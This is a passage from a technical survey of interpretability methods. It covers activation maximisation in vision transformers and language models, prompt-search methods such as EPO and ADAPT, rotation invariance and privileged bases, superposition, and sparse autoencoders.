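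They also proved that knowing a function's maximum and minimum, and where they occur, is generally not enough to predict its values elsewhere. For a neural network, this knowledge doesn't even guarantee that one can tell whether the activation on a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof concerns the worst case, so visualisations may still be informative for typical trained units, as the small gains in the human studies suggest.

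### Reading the picture of a ViT unit

Most of these objections concern the method itself. Repetition, invisible noise, the influence of the restraints and the limits of what a maximum can show all appear on convolutional networks, but none of them depends on convolution, so there is no reason to expect ViTs to be free of them. Geirhos and colleagues' similarity test would have to be repeated on ViTs to measure the size of the mismatch there.

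The channels of a layer are the obvious coordinates to maximise in a convolutional network, but a ViT has no equally obvious choice. A poor choice can produce noise even when the network has readable features elsewhere, so an unreadable image for a key or query isn't evidence that the model is uninterpretable. The feed-forward activations after the GELU are the best place to start.

Each synthetic picture should appear beside the real images that activate the unit most, with a map of the unit's activation on every patch of those images. Ghiasi and colleagues found a unit in layer 6 whose strongest image showed a wolf in grass and snow. The map was bright only on the background, but without it the unit could have been mistaken for a wolf detector. Such maps are less useful in the last block, where information has largely mixed across tokens.

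A unit may respond to several kinds of feature, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that even the nine photographs that excite it most can all show the same one. It therefore helps to include photographs that excite the unit moderately. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it. If a visualisation suggests that a unit detects grass and snow, the next step is to cover the grass and snow in new photographs and measure whether the activation falls.

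## Activation maximisation on language models

As Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?*, activation maximisation cannot change text in small steps as it does an image, because there is no sentence between one that contains "green" and one that contains "red". Finding text that strongly activates a unit therefore requires searching over whole tokens, and gradients are much less useful for that search.

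### Rounding to real words

A program can still run gradient ascent on the tokens' vectors. To get text back, it rounds each optimised vector to the vector of the nearest real token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) on Imaginet, a small recurrent network trained on image captions. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word, where 1 would mean the same direction. After rounding, the texts did worse than phrases taken from the captions. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) still names rounding as an obstacle on current language models.

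Poerner and colleagues also let each position hold a weighted mixture of words. Mixtures stay closer to real words, but rounding a mixture to a single word can still remove the activation. Suppose two words have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a unit's activation is the product of the two entries. An equal mixture is (1, 1), which gives an activation of 1, while either word alone gives 0.

The version that worked turns the mixture into a single word during the search. It uses the Gumbel-softmax, which gives word $v$ the weight

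$$p'_v=\mathrm{softmax}_v\!\left(\frac{\log p_v+g_v}{\tau}\right),$$

where $p_v$ is the weight before this step, $g_v$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that the program slowly lowers. If two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then without the noise they keep those weights at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 the leading word gets 0.98.

With this method, Poerner and colleagues found five-word inputs that activated Imaginet's units more than the best phrases in its captions did. For one unit, the best caption phrase, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", produced an activation of 48. The search found a list of mostly food words, including "calzone" and "pizzas", that produced 64.

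### Why the method failed on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied the Gumbel-softmax to BERT, which is much larger than Imaginet. They started each search from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that activated the neuron most, so even a modest improvement would have produced a higher activation than any sentence in the corpus. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned into gibberish. Other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with, sometimes even when the search could change only one word.

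Single-word inputs made it possible to look for the cause, because a program can try every token in the vocabulary. For one neuron, the token that produced the highest activation was "hands". The search had given "hands" a low weight while the temperature was still high, and could not raise that weight later. It ended with a choice between three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. A token that contributes little to a mixture can therefore be the best one on its own.

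In another sentence, "for" activated the neuron most, but the tokens with the most similar vectors hardly activated it. Gradient ascent needs the activation to rise as the input vector moves towards that of the best token, and here the gradient was almost zero.

The same code could often recover a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially an early one, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. The optimiser also has many numbers to match with a whole layer, but only one with a single neuron. Targeting single neurons may have added to the difficulty in another way. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons Using Feature Textualization* (2023) found that synthesised representations give some insight into BERT's neurons, but that single neurons don't stand for clear-cut units such as words.

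### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization step by step

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, avoid mixtures altogether. Their Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) only ever runs the model on real tokens, and uses gradients just to decide which replacements are worth trying. For a prompt $t$, it maximises

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\lambda H(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation and $H(t)$ is the prompt's cross-entropy. This is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Ordinary text has a low cross-entropy and gibberish a high one. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search will give up for more fluent text.

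The right weight depends on the unit and the reader, so EPO uses eight weights at once, from 0.1 to 10. With the published settings, EPO works as follows.

1. The program starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. It computes the gradient at every position of each prompt. If $g$ is the activation's gradient at a position, replacing token $u$ with $v$ should change the activation by about $g^{T}(e_v-e_u)$, where $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the tokens' vectors. The program ranks the whole vocabulary by this estimate, combined with the one for fluency, and keeps the best 512 tokens for each position.
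3. From each prompt it makes 32 new ones, each with one token replaced by a random choice from these shortlists.
4. It runs the model on all 256 new prompts and measures their actual activation and cross-entropy. For each of the eight weights, it keeps the prompt with the highest $L_\lambda$. One prompt can win for several weights.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, it keeps a single prompt, the best one for a randomly drawn weight, and discards the others.

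Thompson and colleagues found two prompts for the same neuron whose ranking depends on the weight given to cross-entropy. The first has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, and the second has 10.16 and 8.16. The objective is the activation minus the weighted cross-entropy. At a weight of 0.1, it is 6.99 for the first prompt and 9.34 for the second, so the less fluent prompt scores higher. At a weight of 1, the values are 3.86 and 2.00, and the more fluent prompt scores higher.

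Step 5 includes restarts because a search that changes one token at a time often gets stuck. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone leaves a broken word, which makes the prompt less fluent and may not raise the activation. Prompts usually recover within ten rounds of a restart and end up better than before. A full search runs the model on 76,800 short prompts, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

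The model used to make prompts fluent can differ from the one under study, provided both divide text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models produced prompts that were easier to understand.

### What the search found in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on the language model Pythia-12B. In one test, they searched for prompts that would make the model output "dog", by maximising the margin between the logit of "dog" and that of the most likely other token. They rejected prompts that contained "dog", since the search otherwise tended to repeat the target word. The table shows three of the resulting prompts. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. A 12-token piece of the model's training text typically has a perplexity of about 40, and a perplexity of 121 corresponds to a cross-entropy one standard deviation above the average.

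| Prompt | Margin for "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 |
| "canine reading" and fragments of code | 4.62 | 18,840 |

A margin of 0.97 makes "dog" 2.6 times as likely as the next candidate, and a margin of 4.62 makes it about 100 times as likely. However, the input that produces the larger margin no longer resembles a sentence.

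For hidden units, the most detailed case is a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases that introduce examples. Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times from different random prompts. The best activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Someone who ran the search only once might have concluded that the neuron hardly responds to anything.

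Together, the runs show that the neuron responds fairly consistently to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple", and especially strongly to combinations like "ie for example". Almost every prompt that produced an activation above 5 contained such a phrase, but many unrelated prompts produced activations below 5, so "example neuron" describes only the upper part of its range. The prompts that most strongly activated a neuron in layer 3 had no such clear theme. They contained list numbers, words for components and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these have in common.

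They also tested which tokens in a prompt matter by replacing each one with 32 alternatives. If even the best alternative lowers the activation sharply, the exact token is important. This works like occlusion, except that it substitutes real tokens instead of blanking out the original, and it shows which tokens trigger the neuron and which are filler. In the layer 3 neuron's prompts, nearly all of the effect came from the last few tokens.

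### Opposite rankings of the same methods

Later studies mostly apply the search to sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, which are directions that an auxiliary network learns so that only a few are active at a time. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that activate latents in GPT-2 Small and the original 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each latent took about five minutes, and they recommend the method for inspecting single latents rather than whole dictionaries. They had labelled one latent "something is prohibited", but the search contradicted this label by generating prompts that were mostly about meetings.

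*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) collects 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B as a common test, and adds two ways for EPO to escape dead ends. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist has GPT-4o write new prompts modelled on the current ones. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activation and some random others, and has a second language model rewrite the rest. Both methods allow many tokens to change at once.

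Graham and colleagues compared the methods using only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. On the Gemma latents, EPO beat the strongest corpus examples about 95% of the time. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO 60% of the time, but the lower end of the uncertainty interval is barely above 50%, so its advantage is small if it is real. These win rates are more reliable than the reported averages. They divided each activation by the highest recorded value for a corpus example, so no corpus example should score above 1, but one scored 35.

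*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) compared EPO with GCG, the gradient search it is based on, on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. GCG uses the same gradient-ranked replacements but has no fluency penalty. It reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of latents, whereas in ContextBench EPO had done better on 92.4%.

| | ContextBench | ADAPT study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
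| Rounds for EPO | 150 | 50 |
| Prompts that GCG improves in parallel | 1 | 6 |
| EPO beats GCG | 92.4% | 36.8% |

The results are compatible. Most of GCG's prompts fall outside ContextBench's limits, so EPO wins there largely because more of its prompts fall within them. Cardoso and colleagues ignore fluency when scoring, and give GCG six independent attempts while EPO uses part of its search on fluent variants of similar prompts. They also run EPO for a sixth as many rounds as Thompson and colleagues did. Which method is better depends on whether the goal is the highest activation in any text or only in passable text. ContextBench's definition of passable is generous, since its cross-entropy limit of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100.

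### How well the gradient picks replacements

ADAPT, the method that Cardoso and colleagues propose, relies less on gradients. It starts with a beam search, which builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeps the versions with the highest activation. After that, about half of the rounds use gradient-ranked replacements, and the other half use high-probability ones. It develops three groups of prompts separately so that one early success doesn't displace the alternatives. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of latents, EPO on 78.6% and a pure beam search on 84.0%.

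Its design is based on tests of the gradient estimate on 50 latents. Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which ones raised the activation. Tokens at all of these ranks were almost equally likely to raise it, but the largest increases came disproportionately from the top. When they drew replacements from the model's own predictions, many of the tokens that raised the activation had a poor gradient rank. The worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting.

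This weakness makes sense because the estimate extends a straight line from the current token's vector to another that may be far away. Bäuerle and Wexler had found the same problem around "for" in BERT. Still, when Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones included more improvements. The estimate can therefore roughly filter the vocabulary, but it orders the remaining tokens poorly.

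Results also depend heavily on chance. On a set weighted towards difficult latents, repeated GCG runs from the same starting prompt typically differed by 20% of the highest corpus activation. Starting from model-written text beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

### Does fluency make a prompt easier to interpret?

Thompson and colleagues added the fluency term because prompts optimised for activation alone are gibberish. Evidence from ContextBench suggests that cross-entropy is a good measure of fluency. Five people rated 80 texts for fluency, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy. But a fluent prompt doesn't necessarily reveal what the unit responds to.

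Cardoso and colleagues tested this by having three raters, one of them an author, judge prompts for 60 latents. Fifty came from the set weighted towards difficult cases, and the other ten were latents on which the search had beaten the corpus. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation written by the researchers, the strongest corpus examples and three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty of weight 1, and one from ADAPT. A rating of 1 meant no discernible pattern, 3 a pattern that made sense only with the explanation, and 5 an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

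For these latents, the fluency penalty made no significant difference to the interpretability ratings. ADAPT, the better search method, produced prompts that scored significantly higher than GCG's. Among GCG's prompts, activation and rating were positively correlated (0.645). In a separate test of four penalty weights, stronger penalties lowered the activations that GCG reached.

This challenges EPO's premise, but only to a limited extent. The raters already had an explanation, so they were checking for a known pattern in a jumble of tokens. Someone who has to discover the pattern may depend more on readable context. Fluent text might also help to distinguish the several things a neuron may respond to, whereas each latent is supposed to respond to only one. The study tested only one penalty weight with raters, and ADAPT itself applies a penalty late in its search. The penalty may also have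 made prompts both more readable and less activating, with the two effects cancelling out.

A fluency penalty can itself introduce odd text. Shabalin and colleagues found that Gemma assigned high probability to a few unusual fragments, such as "increa", at the start of a text. The penalty therefore favoured these fragments, and they dominated the first position until the researchers put a standard opening before every prompt.

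### Searching a corpus instead

The usual alternative is to run the model over a large collection of text and list the passages that activate the unit most. This takes far less computation when there are many units to study, because one pass records the activations of every latent at once, while an optimiser has to start again for each. Cardoso and colleagues report roughly 80 seconds per search, so covering the 16,384 latents of one of their dictionaries would take about 15 days on a single graphics processor. For one latent or a newly found direction, the optimiser needs less computation than a new pass over a large corpus.

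Claims that optimised prompts beat the corpus depend on the size of the corpus. A typical search on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, covers 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens. Thompson and colleagues compared their prompts for the "example" neuron with a corpus of 500 million tokens. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to that of ordinary text, the optimised prompts still activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the corpus did. For random directions in the residual stream, they used 100 million tokens. EPO reached the highest values when any text was allowed, but the corpus did slightly better when cross-entropy was limited to 6, so much of EPO's advantage on those directions came from unnatural text.

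Optimisation is more useful for triggers that are rare or always occur together with something else. The misspelling "exmaple" is so rare that finding it would take a very large corpus search. In Imaginet, the best caption phrase for a unit that predicts "race" was about horses, while the optimised input contained words for both horses and motorbikes. Captions also contain function words such as "a" and "the" whether or not a unit responds to them. Optimised inputs for the part of Imaginet that predicts visual features rarely contained any, which suggests that this part does not use them.

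An optimiser can also correct a description based on the corpus. For one latent in ContextBench, the strongest corpus examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but prompts about famous people from the past activated it more. For another, the automatic description on Neuronpedia was misleading. GPT-4o failed to activate the latent strongly using that description, while EPO revealed that the latent mostly responds to the number 1.

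Cardoso and colleagues also argue that optimisation gives causal evidence, whereas a corpus search gives only correlations. This is partly right, because an optimiser can separate things that occur together in ordinary text. But a corpus passage causes the activation it produces just as an optimised prompt does, and neither shows by itself which of its tokens were responsible. Replacing tokens one at a time identifies them in both cases.

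### What an activating prompt supports

Anyone can confirm with one forward pass that an activating prompt produces a given activation in a particular model. Such a prompt can therefore refute a claim that a unit responds to only one kind of input. For example, if a unit described as detecting English example phrases also responds to the Spanish word "ejemplo", the description is too narrow.

A failed search proves much less, because a better prompt may still exist. One run on the "example" neuron peaked at 2.4, but other runs found prompts that activated it more strongly. Low activations are informative only after several random starts, and even then the search may have missed a rare trigger.

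The prompt that activates a unit most strongly may also be unlike the text that usually activates it. Text such as "ie for example" combines several triggers that normally occur separately, much as an optimised image repeats a pattern across every patch. As with images, it therefore helps to also look at real examples that activate the unit moderately.

Individual tokens can mislead too. For a latent that responds to repeated tokens, Shabalin and colleagues got a prompt that contained the fragment "shenan" only once. They suspect that the fragment appeared because the latent's direction makes it a likely output, not because it activates the latent. The fluency term could favour such a fragment, since tokens that the model expects lower the cross-entropy.

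When the target is an output logit, the search has even more freedom to reach it by an unexpected route. In a ContextBench task about a politician's new healthcare plan, the goal was to make "rash", in the sense of hasty, the next word. EPO added "shingles", which made the medical sense likely instead. The prompt is evidence that Gemma associates shingles with rashes, but not of how the model evaluates the plan.

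Neither ContextBench nor the ADAPT study tested whether people who read such prompts can predict a unit's activation on new text, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with images. Until someone does, the advice of Geirhos and colleagues to use visualisations to explore rather than confirm applies to prompts too. One can check the supposed meetings latent, for example, by comparing its activations on new sentences of similar length and style, with and without meetings.

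## Which unit to interpret: neuron, channel or learned direction

In convolutional networks, activation maximisation usually targets one channel, because there is evidence that a single channel often detects one recognisable thing. But some of a Transformer's coordinates have no architectural reason to be individually meaningful.

### Evidence that channels have meanings

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested channels against labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each channel, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarged its activation map to the size of the image and marked the area above the threshold. The score for a concept is the area shared by the channel and the concept's label, divided by the total area the two cover. If a channel marks 100 pixels, a lamp covers 200 and they share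 60, the score is 60/(100 + 200 − 60) = 0.25.

A channel counts as a detector if its best score over the dataset exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two 100-pixel regions pass if they share eight pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They also tested whether arbitrary directions match concepts as well as channels do. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and rotated them at random, so that each new channel mixed all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested. In these networks, therefore,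 the original channels match concepts better than random mixtures of them do.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied single neurons (here meaning channels) of Inception-V1 in far more detail. Their strongest example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Synthetic images, photographs and drawn curves all supported this reading, as did the weights connecting these neurons to the layers before and after. When the researchers set the weights by hand to detect curves, the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

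The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to trace, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them could represent 25 different relations. Olah and colleagues therefore define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, and treat the single neuron as a convenient special case.

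### Turning queries and keys together

In an attention head, even that special case is doubtful. For the query $q=(2,1)$ and the key $k=(1,3)$, the match score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Now turn both vectors by the same angle, using

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query becomes (0.4, 2.2) and the key (−1.8, 2.6), and the score is −0.72 + 5.72 = 5 again. This holds for every rotation and every pair of vectors, because $R^{T}R$ is the identity:

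$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk)=q^{T}R^{T}Rk=q\cdot k .$$

Multiplying a head's query and key matrices by the rotation $R$ therefore gives a second model with the same output for every input. The first coordinate of the query is 2 in the original model and 0.4 in the rotated one. An image that maximises this coordinate would differ between the two models even though they behave identically, so it can't reveal much about what either of them does. The same argument applies to the values if the head's output matrix reverses the rotation. It also predicts the result of Ghiasi and colleagues, who failed to get readable images from single coordinates of keys, queries and values. The rotation doesn't change the score between two tokens, so it is better to study that score than the coordinates of either vector.

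Feed-forward layers behave differently because their nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. A ReLU turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). If the layer instead rotates the vector to (2, 1) first, the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (2, −1). The rotated layer therefore computes a different function. GELU also acts on each coordinate separately. The function a feed-forward layer computes thus fixes its axes, as it does for a convolutional layer with a ReLU.

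Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It allows a neuron to specialise in one feature but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Where the rotation argument weakens

Many recent language models encode position by rotating the queries and keys. They split each vector into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Mixing coordinates from different pairs would mix these rates and change the attention scores, so the pairs are no longer interchangeable. Within a pair, the order of two rotations makes no difference, so rotating that pair by the same fixed angle in both the query and the key still leaves every score unchanged. In these models, a pair of coordinates may therefore have its own role, but the two axes inside it remain arbitrary. ViT-B/16 adds its position embeddings at the input, so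 this exception doesn't apply to it.

Some models normalise queries and keys and then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor. If the factors differ, rotating the queries and keys before this scaling generally changes the attention scores, so the choice of coordinate axes matters again.

The residual stream should have no preferred axes either, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices that can absorb a rotation. Layer normalisation is a slight exception, since subtracting the mean singles out one direction. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found strongly preferred axes in a 200-million-parameter language model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values.

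To measure this without a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is 3 for numbers drawn from a bell curve and higher when a few are extreme. It was far above 3 for the residual stream and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They then looked for the cause:

- They replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike. The extreme values remained.
- They rotated a trained model, which would have hurt it if rounding errors depended on the axes. Its loss hardly changed.
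- They trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It learned equally well, and the extreme values appeared along the axes in which the layers computed, not along those of the stream.

They think the most likely cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions, but they did not prove this. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compares Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent. Rotating the parameters before training and reversing the rotation afterwards gives the same model as no rotation under plain stochastic gradient descent, but a different model under Adam.

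Training can therefore favour particular axes even when the architecture does not. But an axis with extreme values needn't correspond to a concept, and most of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had no extreme values. The finding is a reason to watch for outliers when working with the residual stream, but it only weakly supports interpreting the stream's coordinates one by one.

### Six features in four neurons

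Preferred axes don't help if a layer has more features than axes. For example, a layer with four neurons can represent six features by using a different pair of neurons for each, since four neurons form six pairs.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neurons 1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guitar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
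| Clock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stairs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds to three unrelated features: cat faces, car fronts and guitars. The activations of neurons 1 and 2 sum to 2 for a cat face and at most 1 for any other single feature, so a threshold of 1.5 identifies cat faces correctly. This sum is a direction with a single meaning, which none of the individual neurons has.

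The arrangement fails when features occur together. If an image contains both a car front and leaves, all four neurons activate, and the sum of neurons 1 and 2 falsely indicates a cat face. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, and most features of natural images and text are rare.

Rotation and superposition are separate obstacles. Rotation could make queries hard to read coordinate by coordinate even if they held only a few features. Superposition remains a problem under any rotation when there are more features than dimensions, because six features can't each have their own axis in a four-dimensional space.

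### One BERT neuron, three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences reported events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Using only one of these collections would have led to a clear but misleading interpretation of the neuron.

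They then examined more cases from four collections. Two annotators looked at ten sentences at a time without knowing whether these were top or random sentences. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and for 27 of 33 random directions (82%), but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%). The neurons showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections.

This comparison resembles the rotation test on AlexNet but has the opposite result, which the rotation argument may explain. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the final vector of BERT's class token, which belongs to the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on them one at a time, so there was little reason to expect them to be clearer than random directions. The result doesn't show that BERT's feed-forward neurons are equally arbitrary, though people have often treated it as a warning about language-model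 neurons in general.

Random directions still produce patterns because BERT places similar sentences close together. The far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of similar sentences, and each collection has its own clusters. A simple linear classifier could use a sentence's vector alone to identify which of the four collections it came from.

Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rises or falls steadily along a neuron's axis. In the novels, it did for 27% of word-neuron pairs. For 5.9% of pairs, the trend ran the same way in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, about twice the share expected if the trends were unrelated.

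*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to one specific next word may not be subject to the illusion, because their role is to predict that word whatever the context. The study also drew its examples from a mixed corpus, and each neuron's top prompts came from at least two parts of it. The paper acknowledges that a neuron's highest activations could still occur in only one kind of text. Searching several dissimilar collections separately is a better safeguard than searching one large mixture, because the collection with the highest activations can displace the others from the top results.

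### Convolutional neurons are mixed too

The curve detectors of Inception-V1 are probably the best understood neurons in any vision model. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of them, concluded that they have no meaningful second function and together cover every orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found curve detectors at orientations where no single neuron responded. The network represented these detectors as combinations of neurons, so examining neurons individually could not reveal them.

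Gorton also split up neurons with mixed responses. One neuron, which earlier researchers could not classify, separated into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. Another, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, separated into one latent for each curve and a third for both. When Gorton trained SAEs with stronger penalties on activity, the double-curve latent weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests that the double-curve latent was a failure of the SAE.

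Gorton calls this a very early report and supports it with examples, but does not estimate how many neurons are mixed. A later paper on the same network, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also reports features spread over several layers.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared old and new networks directly in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 767 units from nine models with over 1,900 crowd workers. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it most and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The ViT and ConvNeXt scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), but most differences between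 models were not statistically significant.

A score of 80% makes all of the models look more interpretable than they are, because the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset. The researchers repeated the test on two ResNet-50 models with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned what the images that activate a unit most strongly look like, but not how the unit behaves in general.

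### How much of the difficulty is architectural?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested only the feed-forward layers of the ViTs, following the advice of Ghiasi and colleagues. Their result therefore applies to the part of a Transformer that has preferred axes, where units were at most slightly harder to understand than convolutional channels. If they had sampled queries or residual coordinates, the ViT units would probably have been much harder to understand.

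Part of the small remaining gap may come from showing participants whole photographs, which are a poor guide to a unit that responds to a single patch. In one of the two ViTs, the one trained on captions, units in early layers were clearly harder to understand than units in late layers, as one would expect if the photographs were the problem. However, a ResNet trained on captions showed the same trend, so the trend may come from the training data instead.

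The architecture is the main reason that single coordinates of queries, keys, values and the residual stream are hard to interpret. Feed-forward neurons mix meanings largely because of superposition, which convolutional networks have too. Transformers may have more of it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes ViTs as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, but its own measurements don't include one. Counting the meanings per neuron in a ViT and a convolutional network of similar size and training would help settle this.

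### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE addresses both problems, since it learns directions instead of relying on the axes. A common version, the TopK SAE, computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b .$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector at some layer. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the corresponding column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. Training minimizes the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$.

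In the example with four neurons, an SAE with six latents and $k=1$ could recover all six features. The latent for cat faces would weight neurons 1 and 2 by 0.5 each. Its value would be 1 for a cat face, 0.5 for car fronts, guitars, clocks and leaves, and 0 for stairs. When the input is a cat face, this latent has the largest value, so TopK keeps only this one and the decoder outputs (1, 1, 0, 0), the original activation.

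In practice, the work has four steps.

1. **Train the SAE on one layer.** The residual replacement study used ImageNet and trained on the class token and the patch tokens, plus registers where the model had them. Each SAE took 12 to 14 hours on one graphics card. The researchers tried several sizes and values of $k$, and required the squared error to be below 15% of the squared length of $x$. Most deeper layers needed more latents, or more active ones, to reach this standard.
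2. **Choose a latent.** The strongest latent on an image isn't necessarily the one that matters for the prediction. To estimate a latent's effect on the class score, one can multiply the score's gradient with respect to the latent by the difference between its value and its median over the dataset.
3. **View what activates it.** For a ViT, this means the strongest patches, and for a language model the strongest tokens with the surrounding text. To include weaker examples, Gorton divided the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images from each. For language models, prompt search can add triggers that the corpus lacks.
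4. **Intervene.** If the latent's value is $z_i$ and its direction is $d_i$, replacing $x$ with $x+(z'_i-z_i)d_i$ changes it to $z'_i$, for example its median. This leaves the rest of $x$ alone. Replacing $x$ with the SAE's whole output would also discard everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### Why whole images mislead in early layers

The residual replacement study trained SAEs on three ViTs (a supervised classifier, CLIP and DINOv2) and labelled 6,600 latents by hand. It found that early latents often look meaningless in the usual display, which is a row of the images that activate the latent most. An early latent may respond to only one of the 196 patches, about 0.5% of the picture. Its top nine images could then include a dog, a window and a bicycle, although the latent responds to the same small corner in each.

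Showing the patch where a latent activates most strongly solves this. One latent in the first layer detected L-shaped corners that fell within a single patch, but not the same corners when they were split between patches. A convolutional network depends much less on where the corner falls because its filters overlap. For late layers, the researchers also listed the classes of the top images and the classes that the latent's direction favours when multiplied by the classifier's weights.

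With this display, the authors and 16 non-experts rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found latents more interpretable than neurons at every layer. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some latents responded to abstract arrangements such as vanishing points or the gap between two objects. Some features resembled those of Inception-V1. Latents in the second layer responded to curves at specific angles and together covered the full range of angles.

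The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of SAEs. The neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, where the SAEs were trained, and the rotation argument already gives a reason to expect such coordinates to be hard to interpret. Feed-forward neurons after the GELU would be a stronger baseline.

The researchers also tested small sets of latents or neurons, called circuits, by setting everything outside the circuit to its median. They measured how much of the original class score each circuit preserved, after subtracting the score of an empty circuit from both, and averaged the results over circuits of different sizes.

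| Share of the class score retained | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
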